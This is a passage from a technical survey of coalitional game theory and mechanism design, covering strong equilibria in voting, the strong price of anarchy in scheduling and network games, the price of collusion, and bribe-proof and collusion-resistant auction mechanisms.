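| 5 | CAB | CAB |

With honest ballots, voters 1, 2 and 4 rank C last, so the rule eliminates C and removes two of those three voters. It removes voters 1 and 2 if lower numbers go first. The remaining voters, 3 and 4, both rank A below B, so the rule eliminates A next and B wins.

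Honest voting is not a strong equilibrium, because voters 1, 2 and 5 all prefer A to B and can elect A by reporting ACB. Voter 4 can prevent this by moving A to the bottom of her ballot, so that she and voter 3 both rank it last. A can then win only if B and C are both removed, which takes four voters, but voters 3 and 4 stay until A is removed, and only three others are available. C cannot win either, because voters 1 and 2 rank it last. Voters 3 and 4 prefer B to A, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so none of them would join a coalition to elect the alternative they block. The new ballots are therefore a strong equilibrium, and B wins as before.

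A can also win in a strong equilibrium. If voter 4 votes honestly and voter 2 reports ACB, two voters rank B last and two others rank C last, and all four prefer A. In general, an alternative can win in a strong equilibrium exactly when it can win under some choice of which voters and alternatives to remove first. The mechanism therefore implements the rule that accepts all such alternatives, here A and B, but does not guarantee the honest winner.

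Peleg's rules also show that Maskin's impossibility result, which Maskin states for any number of people, fails for some larger electorates. If four of the five voters rank A first, two of them can rank B last and the other two can rank C last. A then wins, and only the fifth voter could want anything else, so A is a strong equilibrium outcome, as the no-veto-power condition requires. Maskin's proof for larger electorates treats several voters as one and assumes that this group has no veto, but under Peleg's rules any two voters can block an alternative.

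### Effectivity functions

An effectivity function describes each coalition's power without the details of a game, by listing the sets of outcomes to which the coalition can restrict the result. In the example, any two voters can exclude one alternative, and any four can exclude two and so choose the winner.

An outcome is in the core if no coalition can restrict the result to outcomes that all its members prefer. C is not in the core, because voters 1, 2 and 4 prefer both A and B to C and can exclude it. A and B are in the core, because only voter 3 prefers both other alternatives to A, only voter 5 prefers both others to B, and no four voters agree on a replacement for either. The core therefore equals the set of strong equilibrium outcomes.

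The weights add up to one more than the number of voters so that they divide power completely. That is, a coalition can exclude a set of alternatives exactly when the other voters cannot force the winner to come from that set. Hervé Moulin and Peleg showed in 1982 that if power is divided in this way and the core is never empty, some mechanism's strong equilibrium outcomes are exactly the core.

Majority voting among three people also divides power completely, but its core is empty when the rankings form the cycle ABC, BCA and CAB, because two voters can always replace the winner with an option they both prefer. Under Peleg's weights, it takes four of the five voters to choose a winner outright. This avoids an empty core, but a majority of three may not get the winner it prefers.

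### What coalition-proofness permits

Coalition-proof implementation is less demanding, because it ignores joint deviations that the members would not carry out. The designer can therefore implement some rules that are neither monotonic nor efficient.

Suppose Ann and Beth each choose whether to pay towards repairing a shared road. They are either both tempted to free-ride or both willing to pay if the other does. Ann's rankings are below, and Beth's are the same with the names swapped.

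| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | Only Beth pays | Both pay | Neither pays | Only Ann pays |
| Willing | Both pay | Only Beth pays | Neither pays | Only Ann pays |

If they are tempted, the only Nash equilibrium is that neither pays, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If they are willing, there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both pay and one in which neither does. Only the first is coalition-proof, because both women prefer it. The game therefore implements the rule that both pay if they are willing and neither pays if they are tempted.

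This rule is not monotonic, because "neither pays" stops being acceptable when the two women become willing, even though it does not fall in either's ranking. So no mechanism can implement the rule in Nash or strong Nash equilibrium. The usual proof that monotonicity is necessary fails for coalition-proof equilibrium because a change in preferences can lead people to keep to a deviation they would previously have abandoned. Ann and Beth prefer paying together to not paying whether or not they are willing, but they would keep an agreement to pay only if they were willing.

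### Menu auctions

Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied menu auctions in 1986. Each bidder offers the auctioneer a payment for every possible decision, and the auctioneer chooses the decision with the highest total payment. Suppose a council can build a path along route X, Y or Z and cares only about the payments.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Value to Beth | 0 | 6 | 5 |
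| Ann's truthful offer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Beth's truthful offer | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Z is the efficient choice, with a total value of 10. But in one Nash equilibrium, Ann offers 6 for X, Beth offers 6 for Y and neither offers anything for Z. The council then builds X or Y, and neither woman gains anything. Getting Z built alone would leave either of them worse off, because she would have to offer at least 6 for something worth 5 to her.

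A bidder's offers are "truthful" if the difference between her offer for any decision and her offer for the auctioneer's equilibrium decision equals the difference in how much she values them, except that no offer goes below zero. Ann values X at 1 more than Z, so she offers 1 more for it. With the offers in the table, the council collects 2 whatever it does. If it chooses Z, Ann and Beth each end up with 4. Neither can do better alone, since getting her favourite route would cost her 2 and leave her with 4 again. Both prefer this equilibrium to the first one, so the first is not coalition-proof.

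The truthful equilibrium is not strong, because the women could each offer 0.1 for Z and nothing for the other routes, and both would get 4.9. But Ann could then offer 0.3 for X and get 5.7, so the deal would not last. Bernheim and Whinston proved that truthful equilibria are always efficient and coalition-proof, and that every coalition-proof equilibrium gives the bidders the same payoffs as some truthful one. Coalition-proofness is the more useful concept here because it removes the wasteful equilibrium without rejecting the efficient one.

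*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) studies payments between voters instead. Before the vote, they can sign contracts that make payments depend on which alternative wins. If the voting rule lets people veto unfavourable outcomes, there is always a strong Nash equilibrium in which nobody is worse off than without an agreement, and every such equilibrium maximises total welfare. The contracts let voters compensate people who would otherwise use their veto.

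### Would these games work in practice?

Many mechanisms in this theory are hard to imagine in use outside a proof. In some, people compete to name the highest number. Since there is always a higher number, the contest has no equilibrium if they want different outcomes. The proofs use this to remove bad equilibria, but it doesn't help predict what real people would do.

For Nash-type implementation, *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) gives a good reply by showing that finite mechanisms can implement exactly the Maskin monotonic rules in correlated equilibrium, where people may coordinate their actions through shared random signals. However, a correlated equilibrium only has to resist deviations by individuals. For groups, Peleg's procedures are a more direct answer because they need only ordinary ballots. If a voting rule treats all voters alike, lets no single voter exclude an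 alternative, and implements a set of acceptable outcomes in strong equilibrium, then that set must come from one of these procedures. Designers who want simple ballots and strong equilibria therefore have few other options.

Even Peleg's procedures require voters to know a lot. Voter 4 has to realise that she should rank A last, although she likes it better than C. Expecting this might be reasonable in a committee whose members know each other well, but not in a national election.

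Huiyi Guo and Nicholas Yannelis studied this problem in 2022 for mechanisms that must work whatever people believe about each other's preferences. If the mechanism must also work whatever coalitions can form, few rules can be implemented. But if the designer knows something about which coalitions can form, she can sometimes implement rules that she could not if people acted alone, because the coalitions remove bad equilibria, as they do under the median rule.

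Coalitions can also undermine a mechanism that relies on people limiting each other's choices. Hayashi and colleagues consider people who share a long-term goal but can each resist only a few temptations. A mechanism can help them reach it by giving each person control of a few options. If they can act as a group, no mechanism works, because together they control every option, including more temptations than they can resist.

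## How much is lost in outcomes that no coalition wants to leave?

A designer who implements a rule in equilibrium chooses the game, but on a road network or a shared computer cluster the game is largely given. Drivers pick their own routes and users pick their own machines, and the result may be less efficient than what a central planner would choose. Coalitions can reduce this inefficiency, because a group can leave a bad equilibrium that no member could leave alone, but they can also increase it.

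### The price of anarchy

In 1999, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring the loss by dividing the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible cost. Papadimitriou later named this ratio the price of anarchy. *Strong price of anarchy* (Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, 2009) replaces the worst Nash equilibrium with the worst strong Nash equilibrium. The resulting ratio, the strong price of anarchy, is never higher than the ordinary price of anarchy, but it is undefined if the game has no strong equilibrium.

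Suppose Ann and Beth each have a machine and a computing job. Each job takes e hours on its owner's machine, where e is small, and 1 hour on the other. Each woman wants to minimize the load on the machine she uses, which is the total time of the jobs there, and a schedule is judged by its highest load. If each uses the other's machine, both loads are 1. Ann cannot gain by moving alone, because she would share her machine with Beth's job and have a load of 1 + e. The same holds for Beth, so this schedule is a Nash equilibrium. Its highest load is 1/e times the minimum, a ratio that grows without bound as e shrinks. But Ann and Beth can switch machines together and lower both loads to e, so the strong price of anarchy in this example is 1.

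The same thing can happen when people share costs. Suppose n users share a link that costs n, so each pays 1. Another link between the same two points costs slightly more than 1, but nobody uses it. A user who switched alone would pay the new link's full cost, so nobody switches, and the group pays almost n times as much as it needs to. If they all switched, each would pay only about 1/n.

*Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing* (Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues, 2007) suggests that the strong price of anarchy measures the loss from selfishness without the loss from poor coordination. In both examples, poor coordination causes the whole loss.

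### Scheduling jobs on machines

Coordination does not improve the worst case if all m machines are identical. Suppose the busiest machine has load L in a Nash equilibrium. If it has only one job, the schedule is optimal. Otherwise its smallest job takes at most L/2, and since the owner does not want to move it, every other machine has a load of at least L/2. The loads therefore add up to at least (m + 1)L/2. The highest load in any schedule is at least the average, so L is at most 2 − 2/(m + 1) times the smallest possible highest load.

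Strong equilibria can be just as bad. Suppose there are three machines, three jobs that take 3 hours and three that take 1 hour. Two long jobs share the first machine, the third long job has the second to itself, and the short jobs share the last. The highest load is 6 hours, although pairing each long job with a short one would reduce it to 4. A long job on the first machine can gain only by moving to the last machine after a short job has left. But that short job would have to join a long one, so its owner would face a load of at least 4 hours instead of 3. The ratio of 6 to 4 is 1.5, the highest the bound allows with three machines.

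If each job can take a different time on each machine, the price of anarchy is unlimited, as in the first example. Andelman and colleagues proved that the strong price of anarchy is between m and 2m − 1, and Fiat and colleagues showed that it is exactly m. Their proof lists the machines from the highest load to the lowest in a strong equilibrium:

1. The lowest load is at most the optimal cost. Otherwise everyone would gain by switching together to the optimal schedule.
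2. Each load exceeds the next by at most the optimal cost. If some gap were larger, the owners of all the jobs above the gap could move to their optimal machines. On a machine above the gap, their load would be at most the optimal cost. On one below it, it would be at most that machine's old load plus the optimal cost. All of them would gain.
3. There are m − 1 gaps, so the highest load is at most m times the optimal cost.

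An example with three people shows how the loss can reach m. Ann's job takes 1 hour on machine 1 or machine 3. Beth's takes 2 hours on machine 2 and 1 hour on machine 1. Cara's takes 3 hours on machine 3 and 1 hour on machine 2. Ann uses machine 1, Beth machine 2 and Cara machine 3. Ann has no reason to move because she cannot finish in less than 1 hour. Beth can gain only if Ann leaves machine 1, and Cara can gain only if Beth leaves machine 2. If Ann moved to machine 3 as a favour, all three could finish in an hour. The worst case therefore depends on assuming that people join a coalition only if they strictly gain.

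Related machines, which differ only in speed, fall between these two cases. Artur Czumaj and Berthold Vöcking had shown that their price of anarchy is of order log m/log log m. In the worst case, each group of machines is half as fast as the one before. The single fastest machine might have 12 jobs that each take it an hour, each machine in the next group 11 jobs that each take it an hour, each machine in the third group 10, and so on. A job that moved alone from the fastest machine to the next group would take 2 hours there, so it would face a load of 13 instead of 12. Yet there are enough slower machines for every job to have one to itself, with a load of 2.

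Fiat and colleagues found that a coalition can improve on this equilibrium. The 12 jobs on the fastest machine move to 12 different machines in the third group, where each takes 4 hours. Each of those machines sends back three jobs, which take 15 minutes each on the fastest machine. The first 12 owners now wait 10 − 3 + 4 = 11 hours instead of 12, and the other 36 wait 36 × 1/4 = 9 hours instead of 10. To prevent such exchanges, Fiat and colleagues add machines of intermediate speeds until machines two groups away are too slow to be worth using. Producing the same loss then requires many more machines, so the bound for a given number of machines is lower.

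| Machines | Price of anarchy | Strong price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2 − 2/(m + 1) | 2 − 2/(m + 1) |
| Differ only in speed | Order log m/log log m | Order log m/(log log m)² |
| Each job's time can vary by machine | Unlimited | m |

*Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (2017) studies two machines where each job has a favourite and runs s times slower on the other. The strong price of anarchy is again bounded, and the bound improves as s increases.

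### How large do the coalitions have to be?

Small coalitions may not help at all. Suppose there are m machines and m players, each player has one job that is quick only on her own machine, and everyone uses her neighbour's machine. A group with fewer than m members cannot fix this, because somebody in it would have to share a machine with a slow job. The loss is therefore unlimited if coalitions are limited to k members, where k is less than m.

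For larger k, Fiat and colleagues show that the worst ratio is of order m(n − m + 1)/(k − m + 1), where n is the number of jobs. Their bounds for two machines and 100 jobs are as follows.

| Largest coalition | Worst ratio is at least | Worst ratio is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 2 | 99 | 198 |
| 10 | 11 | 40 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 7.92 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

The lower bound of 11 comes from an example with one large job and 99 small ones. The large job takes 1 hour on machine 1 and 11 hours on machine 2. Each small job takes 1/9 of an hour on machine 1 and 1/99 of an hour on machine 2. If every job is on its slower machine, both loads are 11 hours. The large job's owner gains by switching only if more than an hour of work leaves machine 1, which requires at least ten small jobs to move. No small job's owner gains by switching unless the large job also moves. The smallest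 coalition that can gain therefore has 11 members, so if coalitions are limited to ten, both loads can stay at 11 hours when they could be 1.

### Sharing the cost of a network

In a fair connection game, each user chooses a path between two points in a network, and the users of each link split its cost equally. *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games* (Epstein, Feldman and Mansour, 2007) shows that if everyone wants to connect the same two points, a strong equilibrium always exists and has the lowest possible cost. This result covers the example with two links.

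If users need different connections, coordination may not remove the whole loss. Suppose four users can split the cost of a shared link equally, or use private links that cost 12, 6, 4 and 3. The shared link costs 12.1, so each user's share is at least 12.1/4, or just over 3. The user with the cheapest private link therefore won't join, and the others then decline in turn, as in the worst case for Moulin mechanisms with Shapley shares. All four use their private links and pay 25 in total, about twice the minimum. With n users, the same construction gives a ratio of total cost to minimum cost of almost H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the same sum as for those mechanisms.

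In a fair connection game with n users, every strong equilibrium costs at most H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the minimum. If all n users switched to the optimal network together, at least one would not gain, so she already pays no more than she would there. If the other n − 1 switched without her, at least one of them would not gain either. That user pays at most what she would if those n − 1 had the optimal network to themselves, because anyone else's presence could only lower her share. Repeating this argument until nobody is left bounds every user's payment. A link used by j people in the optimal network contributes at most its cost times H(j) to the sum of these bounds, and since j is at most n, the total is at most H(n) times the minimum.

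Coordination thus reduces the worst ratio from n to H(n), or from 1,000 to about 7.5 with a thousand users. Albers (2008), in *On the value of coordination in network design*, finds a similar drop in several other versions of the game, including some with users of different weights. She also notes that in most of these settings, the worst strong equilibrium is essentially as good as the best ordinary Nash equilibrium. The four private links, for example, are the only Nash equilibrium, so a planner who could recommend any equilibrium would do no better.

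The loss also depends on the payment rule. In a general connection game, users can offer any amount for each link, and a link gets built if the offers cover its cost. Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2009) show in *Strong equilibrium in cost sharing connection games* that every strong equilibrium of such a game is optimal. In the example, the first user could offer most of the 12.1, and the others could offer less than the cost of their private links.

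### Coalitional smoothness

*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) presents a general version of the argument about users refusing to switch, called coalitional smoothness. It adapts a method by Tim Roughgarden that considers how each player would fare if she alone switched to her strategy in the optimal outcome.

Let s be a strong equilibrium and s* an optimal outcome. At least one player does not gain if everyone switches to s*. We number her n, remove her from the coalition, and repeat the argument to number the others. Player i's cost in s is therefore at most cᵢ(s*₁, …, s*ᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, …, sₙ), her cost when players 1 to i switch and the rest do not. Suppose that, for every numbering, these upper bounds add up to at most λC(s*) + μC(s), where C is the total cost and μ is less than 1. Then C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), so the strong price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). The fair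 connection game has λ = H(n) and μ = 0.

The method can also give a bound without assuming diminishing returns to participation, which bounds for ordinary Nash equilibria usually require. This works for games in which each player's payoff is at least what she adds to total welfare, the payoffs add up to no more than total welfare, and nobody's participation lowers it. As the players switch in turn, the payoffs in question add up to at least the optimal welfare minus the equilibrium welfare, so every strong equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* also considers groups that keep changing their plans and never settle. In smooth games, their average performance is worse than the bound for strong equilibria by at most a factor of order log n.

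### Traffic, selfish and altruistic

In a linear congestion game, the delay on each road is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the number of drivers on it, and the social cost is the total delay. The price of anarchy is 2.5. Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair showed in 2009 that the strong price of anarchy is also 2.5 if drivers may have different sets of routes, but lower if they all have the same set.

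Coordination may not help drivers escape a bad outcome. Suppose the roads form a tree in which two roads branch off each one, and each driver can use either a particular road or one of its branches. Each additional driver adds two thirds as much delay on a branch as on the road above it. If everyone uses her upper road, each road has two drivers. A driver who moved down would be the third on her lower road, so her delay would not change. She would gain only if someone already on that road also moved down. We can choose the roads at the ends of the tree so that the last drivers have no reason to move, and then nobody above them does either. The scheduling example relies on the same kind of chain. Here, it brings the ratio as close to 2.5 as we like.

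In *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) study drivers who try to minimise the total delay instead of their own. If these drivers act alone, the price of anarchy rises to 3. Suppose drivers live around a ring, and each has her own road, where the delay in minutes equals the number of drivers on it. Everybody takes her neighbour's road instead, which adds a 2-minute detour, so each trip takes 3 minutes instead of 1. A selfish driver would go back to her own road and cut her trip to 2 minutes. An altruistic driver has no reason to switch, because she would delay the driver already there by a minute, which cancels her own saving.

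Drivers can leave a bad outcome more easily as a group. If k neighbours switch together, they save k detours and only one of their roads ends up with two drivers, which adds 2 minutes to the total whatever the group's size. So they keep their routes only if the detour takes at most 2/k minutes. The worst ratio on a large ring is then 1 + 2/k, which is 3 for individuals, 2 for pairs and 1.2 for groups of ten. If everyone can switch together, there is no loss.

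An equilibrium always exists for altruistic groups of any size, because no group can improve on an outcome that minimises the total delay. Ferguson and colleagues use linear programs to bound the worst ratio over all such games. They classify roads by how many drivers use them in the equilibrium, in the optimum or in both. They then average the equilibrium condition over all groups of a given size, which gives one linear inequality for each size up to k, and a computer can search for the worst combination of roads. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) shows that this method gives the exact ratio for a related class of resource allocation problems. Larger groups improve the guarantee in every kind of congestion game that Ferguson and colleagues plot.

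### When no strong equilibrium exists

All these bounds apply only to games that have a strong equilibrium. Scheduling games always have one. One such equilibrium is a schedule that minimizes the highest load, then the second-highest load, and so on. If a coalition could gain by leaving this schedule, the highest load among the machines it affected would fall, so the schedule would not have minimized the loads in this order. This equilibrium is also optimal.

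However, whether a stable schedule exists depends on what counts as a gain. Suppose three one-hour jobs with different owners run on two identical machines, so that two jobs share a machine and their owners each have a load of 2. If one of these owners moves her job, her load is still 2, but the other's falls to 1. If owners are willing to move whenever it helps someone else and doesn't hurt them, no schedule is stable. Randomising can also make a schedule unstable. If both owners independently move with probability 1/4, each has an expected load of 1.875 instead of 2. Andelman and colleagues show that with at least five identical machines and more than three times as many equal jobs as machines, no equilibrium is stable when coalitions of four can randomise, even if everyone was already randomising.

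In network creation games, people buy links at a price α each and want short distances to everyone else. If α is at least 2, the strong price of anarchy is at most 2, while the ordinary price of anarchy can be 3 or more. If α is between 1 and 2, there is generally no strong equilibrium with six or more people. *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games* (2009) objects that strong equilibrium almost forces a good outcome in these games, because everyone can redesign the network together. It instead considers groups that can change only one link at a time. The objection is fair when a low strong price of anarchy is treated as a prediction, since few large groups can coordinate so completely.

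We can also measure how much a coalition stands to gain. An outcome is an α-strong equilibrium if no coalition can reduce every member's cost by a factor of more than α. (This α is not the price of links.) *Approximate Strong Equilibrium in Job Scheduling Games* (Feldman and Tamir, 2014) gives an example with three identical machines. Two 5-hour jobs share the first machine, and the other two machines each have a 3-hour job and a 2-hour job. No job can reduce its load by moving alone. But if the 5-hour jobs move to different machines and the 2-hour jobs take their place, each 5-hour job's load falls from 10 to 8 and each 2-hour job's load falls from 5 to 4. Each member improves by a factor of 5/4, the most that a coalition can guarantee all its members in any Nash equilibrium on three machines.

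With m identical machines, every Nash equilibrium is a (2 − 2/(m + 1))-strong equilibrium, meaning that no coalition can reduce every member's load by more than that factor. The factor equals the price of anarchy, because a coalition that did better would lower the highest load on the machines involved by more than the price of anarchy allows. People who lose something by switching machines might therefore stay where they are.

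The bound applies only to the member who gains least. Another member's load can fall by an arbitrarily large factor, and she might be willing to pay the others to join. The deviation can also hurt outsiders, such as the owners of the 3-hour jobs in the example, whose loads rise from 5 to 8. Feldman and Tamir show that an outsider's load can rise only by a factor of less than 2. An operator can lower both bounds by assigning the longest jobs first, each to the machine with the lowest load so far. On three machines, no coalition can then reduce every member's load by a factor of more than about 1.11, and an outsider's load rises by less than half.

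### The price of collusion

Coordination can also make outcomes worse. In 2006, Ara Hayrapetyan, Éva Tardos and Tom Wexler studied fixed coalitions, where each person belongs to one group and each group minimises its members' total cost. The price of collusion is the factor by which such groups can worsen the outcome. Andelman and colleagues recount that it can be arbitrarily high.

One reason is that a group ignores the harm it does to outsiders. Suppose Ann and Beth can each use a private road, which takes 1 minute for one driver and 5 for two, or a town road that 100 other people have to use. The town road takes no time unless Ann or Beth joins, in which case it takes everyone on it 6 minutes. If both are on the private road, neither acting alone would leave a 5-minute trip for a 6-minute one. As a pair, they can cut their total from 10 minutes to 7 by sending one of them through town,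 which adds a total of 600 minutes to the other drivers' trips.

Collusion can even hurt every group that colludes. Suppose Ann and Beth live on one road, and Cara and Dee on another. Each road takes 1, 7, 9 or 11 minutes with one, two, three or four drivers, and using the other pair's road adds a 3-minute detour. If all four act independently, then in the only equilibrium everyone stays on her own road and each trip takes 7 minutes. If Ann and Beth act as a pair, they reduce their total time by sending one of them to the other road. The same is true of Cara and Dee, whatever Ann and Beth do.

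| Who colludes | Total for Ann and Beth | Total for Cara and Dee |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14 | 14 |
| Ann and Beth | 13 | 18 |
| Both pairs | 17 | 17 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the pairs. In contrast, everyone staying on her own road is a strong equilibrium and minimises total delay, so the strong price of anarchy is 1.

The two results do not conflict, because they make different assumptions about which coalitions can form. In a strong equilibrium, no possible group can make all its members better off by deviating together. When both pairs collude, the two drivers who take detours could agree to go home together, and each would cut her trip from 10 minutes to 7, so the bad outcome is not a strong equilibrium. When the pairs are fixed, these two drivers cannot make that agreement because they belong to different pairs.

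The pairs also have a different goal, which is to minimize their total driving time. When Ann and Beth leave the good outcome, one of them drives for 12 minutes instead of 7 so that the other can drive for 1. Strong equilibrium does not count this as a successful deviation because one member loses, but a pair that cares only about its total would accept it. Allowing more coalitions without changing anyone's goal can only remove equilibria, so the worst equilibrium cannot get worse. Merging people into groups with a common goal changes the game and can create new equilibria.

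Some networks prevent this harm. Umang Bhaskar, Lisa Fleischer and Chien-Chung Huang studied groups that can divide their traffic between routes. They found that if everyone travels between the same two points, and the network consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side, collusion never raises the total delay above what many small independent drivers would cause.

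## What survives when coalition members can pay one another?

The drivers in each pair in the last example cared only about their combined driving time, so one took a detour to help the other. Side payments give selfish people the same reason to help each other, because a joint lie is then worthwhile whenever it raises the coalition's total payoff.

Suppose a seller has one unit and offers it at a fixed price of 5 to people in a queue. The first person values it at 6 and the second at 10. The first buys it and gains 1. If she declines, the second buys it and gains 5. Both are therefore better off if the second pays the first a bribe between 1 and 5 to decline.

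Without bribes, the first person would lose 1 by declining. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) proves that offering prices to people in a fixed order is strongly group strategy-proof, leaving aside people who value the unit at exactly the price. The bribe therefore works even against a strongly group strategy-proof mechanism.

If the seller has enough units for everyone, the same price is safe from side payments. The second person can buy a unit whatever the first does, so she has no reason to pay the first person.

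Side payments also defeat Moulin mechanisms, and the loss they must cover can be tiny. In an example from Goldberg and Hartline, a Moulin mechanism splits a cost of 100 equally among the users of a service. One person values the service at 0.99, 98 people value it at 1, and one values it at 100. If everyone is honest, only the last person gets the service, and she pays the whole cost. If the first person claims a value of 1, all 100 people get it for 1 each. The first person then loses 0.01, which the last can reimburse from her gain of 99.

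### Efficient public decisions

*On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) studies mechanisms that build a public project exactly when its total reported value is at least zero. Such a mechanism is strategy-proof only if it is a Groves mechanism. A Groves mechanism pays each person the total value that the others report if the project is built. It also pays or charges her an amount that depends only on the others' reports.

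No Groves mechanism makes honesty best for the total payoff of every pair. Suppose everyone outside a pair reports zero, and treat the pair as one person. Honesty is best for this combined person only if the mechanism is also a Groves mechanism for her. Since the outsiders' reports total zero, her payment must then be a constant, K. But when the project goes ahead, the mechanism pays each member what the other reported, so the extra amounts must cancel these payments.

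| Report of member 1 | Report of member 2 | Project | Required sum of the two extra amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | K − 2 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | K |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | K |
| −1 | −1 | No | K |

Each member's extra amount depends only on the other's report. The first and last rows therefore contain the same four amounts as the two middle rows, and should have the same total. But one total is 2K − 2 and the other is 2K, so no such mechanism exists.

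Green and Laffont extend this result to any single coalition size above one. For example, a designer cannot ignore pairs and protect the mechanism only against groups of five.

Collusion may be less of a problem in large populations. A coalition that exaggerates its support without knowing the other reports may have to pay more for a project than it is worth to its members. In a model where the other reports are normally distributed around zero, the best joint lie is for each member to report roughly the coalition's combined value. As the population grows, the coalition is less likely to change the decision, so its expected gain shrinks.

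The probability that any small coalition can gain more than a fixed amount per member approaches zero. The introduction defines "small" as less than the square root of the population, but the conclusion uses the sixth root, which is what the proof's bound supports. In a population of a million, the sixth root means coalitions of fewer than ten people, while the square root would mean fewer than a thousand.

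### Schummer's theorem on bribes

Payments between participants limit the choice of rules even when efficiency is not required. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, asks which rules can withstand a deal between just two people. A rule is bribe-proof if it is strategy-proof and nobody can pay another person to misreport so that both gain. Here, only one of the two misreports, and they know each other's preferences and trust each other to keep the deal.

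A domain is connected if any admissible preference can change gradually into any other without leaving the domain. If the domain is connected and there are finitely many outcomes, Ann's report cannot affect Beth's payoff under a bribe-proof rule.

In the proof, only Ann's report changes. Strategy-proofness fixes her payment for each outcome, so she has a finite menu of options. As her preferences change gradually, she switches options only when she is indifferent between the two. If Beth preferred one of them, she could pay Ann a tiny bribe to choose it, so Beth's payoff must be the same before and after every switch. Beth's payoff also cannot change while Ann's option stays the same, since Ann would then accept a tiny bribe to change her report.

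A rule can still respond to reports if it compensates people exactly. In one of Schummer's examples, Ann and Beth each have an air conditioner in their office. Beth's is quiet, but Ann's is noisy and always costs Beth 1 when it is on. The rule lets each woman control her own machine and makes Ann pay Beth 1 whenever Ann's is on. Beth then doesn't care what Ann chooses, so neither has a reason to bribe the other.

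The median rule on a line is also bribe-proof if each voter's loss equals the distance between her peak and the outcome. If the outcome moves away from the median peak, the median voter loses exactly the distance moved, and nobody else gains more than that. This exception can fail when only some points on the line are possible outcomes. Suppose the outcome has to be 1, 2 or 3, and the voters have peaks at 1, 2.4 and 3. If everyone reports honestly, the outcome is 2, the closest option to the median peak. Moving it to 3 gives the voter with peak 3 a gain of 1, while the median voter loses only 0.2, so a bribe of 0.5 benefits both. The rule can also fail on a continuous line if the median voter cares less about the outcome than someone else does.

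Schummer extends the theorem to infinitely many outcomes when the domain is smoothly connected, meaning that we can move between any two admissible preferences so that the value of every outcome changes smoothly and at a bounded rate. Preferences based on distance fail this condition because the value of a point rises as the peak approaches it and abruptly starts to fall once the peak passes.

A bribe-proof rule must ignore all reports if the domain is also rich enough, meaning that for every admissible preference and every outcome, another admissible preference values that outcome more highly relative to all the others. The air-conditioner example violates this condition because Beth's loss from the noise is always exactly 1. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) reaches the same conclusion with a weaker richness condition and without requiring smooth connectedness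 or a finite set of outcomes.

### Why only posted prices survive

Goldberg and Hartline prove a similar result for services where each person's preferences are described by one number, her value for being served. They call a mechanism t-truthful if honest reports always maximise the total payoff of every coalition of up to t people. For any t of at least 2, the t-truthful mechanisms are exactly those that post prices in advance. Each person's price, or her chance of being served at each bid if the mechanism randomises, cannot depend on anyone else's report. A mechanism that is t-truthful for pairs is therefore t-truthful for coalitions of every size.

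To see why, suppose Ann raises her bid from 4 to 8 in k equal steps. If her true value were the bid at the start of a step, then by taking that step she would lose at most its length, 4/k, times the resulting increase in her chance of being served. Beth cannot gain more than this from the step, because otherwise she could bribe Ann to take it. The increases in Ann's chance add up to at most 1, so Beth's total gain is at most 4/k. Since k can be as large as we like, Beth gains nothing. The same argument applies when Ann lowers her bid, so Ann's report cannot affect Beth.

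The queue fails this test because the second person gets an offer only if the first declines. A lottery among those willing to pay 5 also fails. With values of 6 and 10, the pair's expected total payoff is 3 if both enter and 5 if the person with the lower value stays out. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) notes that colluders can also overbid to change the odds of such a lottery without changing the price. It proposes identifying likely colluders with a classifier, which may be imprecise, and setting a uniform price from other people's bids. A seller without such information could choose one person before seeing any bids and offer the unit only to her.

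Posted prices can be very inefficient when supply is limited. Suppose a seller has one unit and three bidders, and wants to guarantee at least half the highest possible value on average. If only one bidder wants the unit, she must get it with probability at least 1/2. Under posted prices, her chance cannot depend on the other bids, so it must be just as high when all three want the unit equally. The same is true of each bidder, so the seller would need at least 1.5 units on average, which is more than the one available.

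With unlimited supply, a price of zero is efficient, but posted prices can earn poor revenue. Suppose everybody has the same value V, which the seller does not know, and the probability that V is at least v is 1/v for every v from 1 to 1,000. Any price p in this range sells with probability 1/p, so it earns 1 per person on average. If the seller knew V, she could charge exactly that and earn about 7.9 per person on average. Therefore no posted price, even a random one, can guarantee more than about 13% of the revenue from the best single price.

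### Random rounding

A seller can do better if she accepts a small risk of collusion. Goldberg and Hartline design an auction for unlimited supply that, with high probability, leaves a coalition of up to t people with no profitable lie. One version works as follows:

1. Consider only the prices 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and count the bids at or above each.
2. Draw a random number y between 0 and 1. Round each count down to the nearest number of the form 2^(j + y), where j is a whole number.
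3. Multiply each price by its rounded count, and choose the price that gives the highest result. Everyone who bid at least this price buys at it.

Suppose 1,000 people bid at least 8. Ten colluders can change this count by at most ten, so it stays between 990 and 1,010. If y is 0.5, the possible rounded counts include 724 and 1,448, so every number in this range becomes 724 and the colluders have no effect. They can change the rounded count only if a rounding point falls within the range, which happens with probability of about 2.9%. With a count of 100, the probability is 29%, so this protection works best in large markets.

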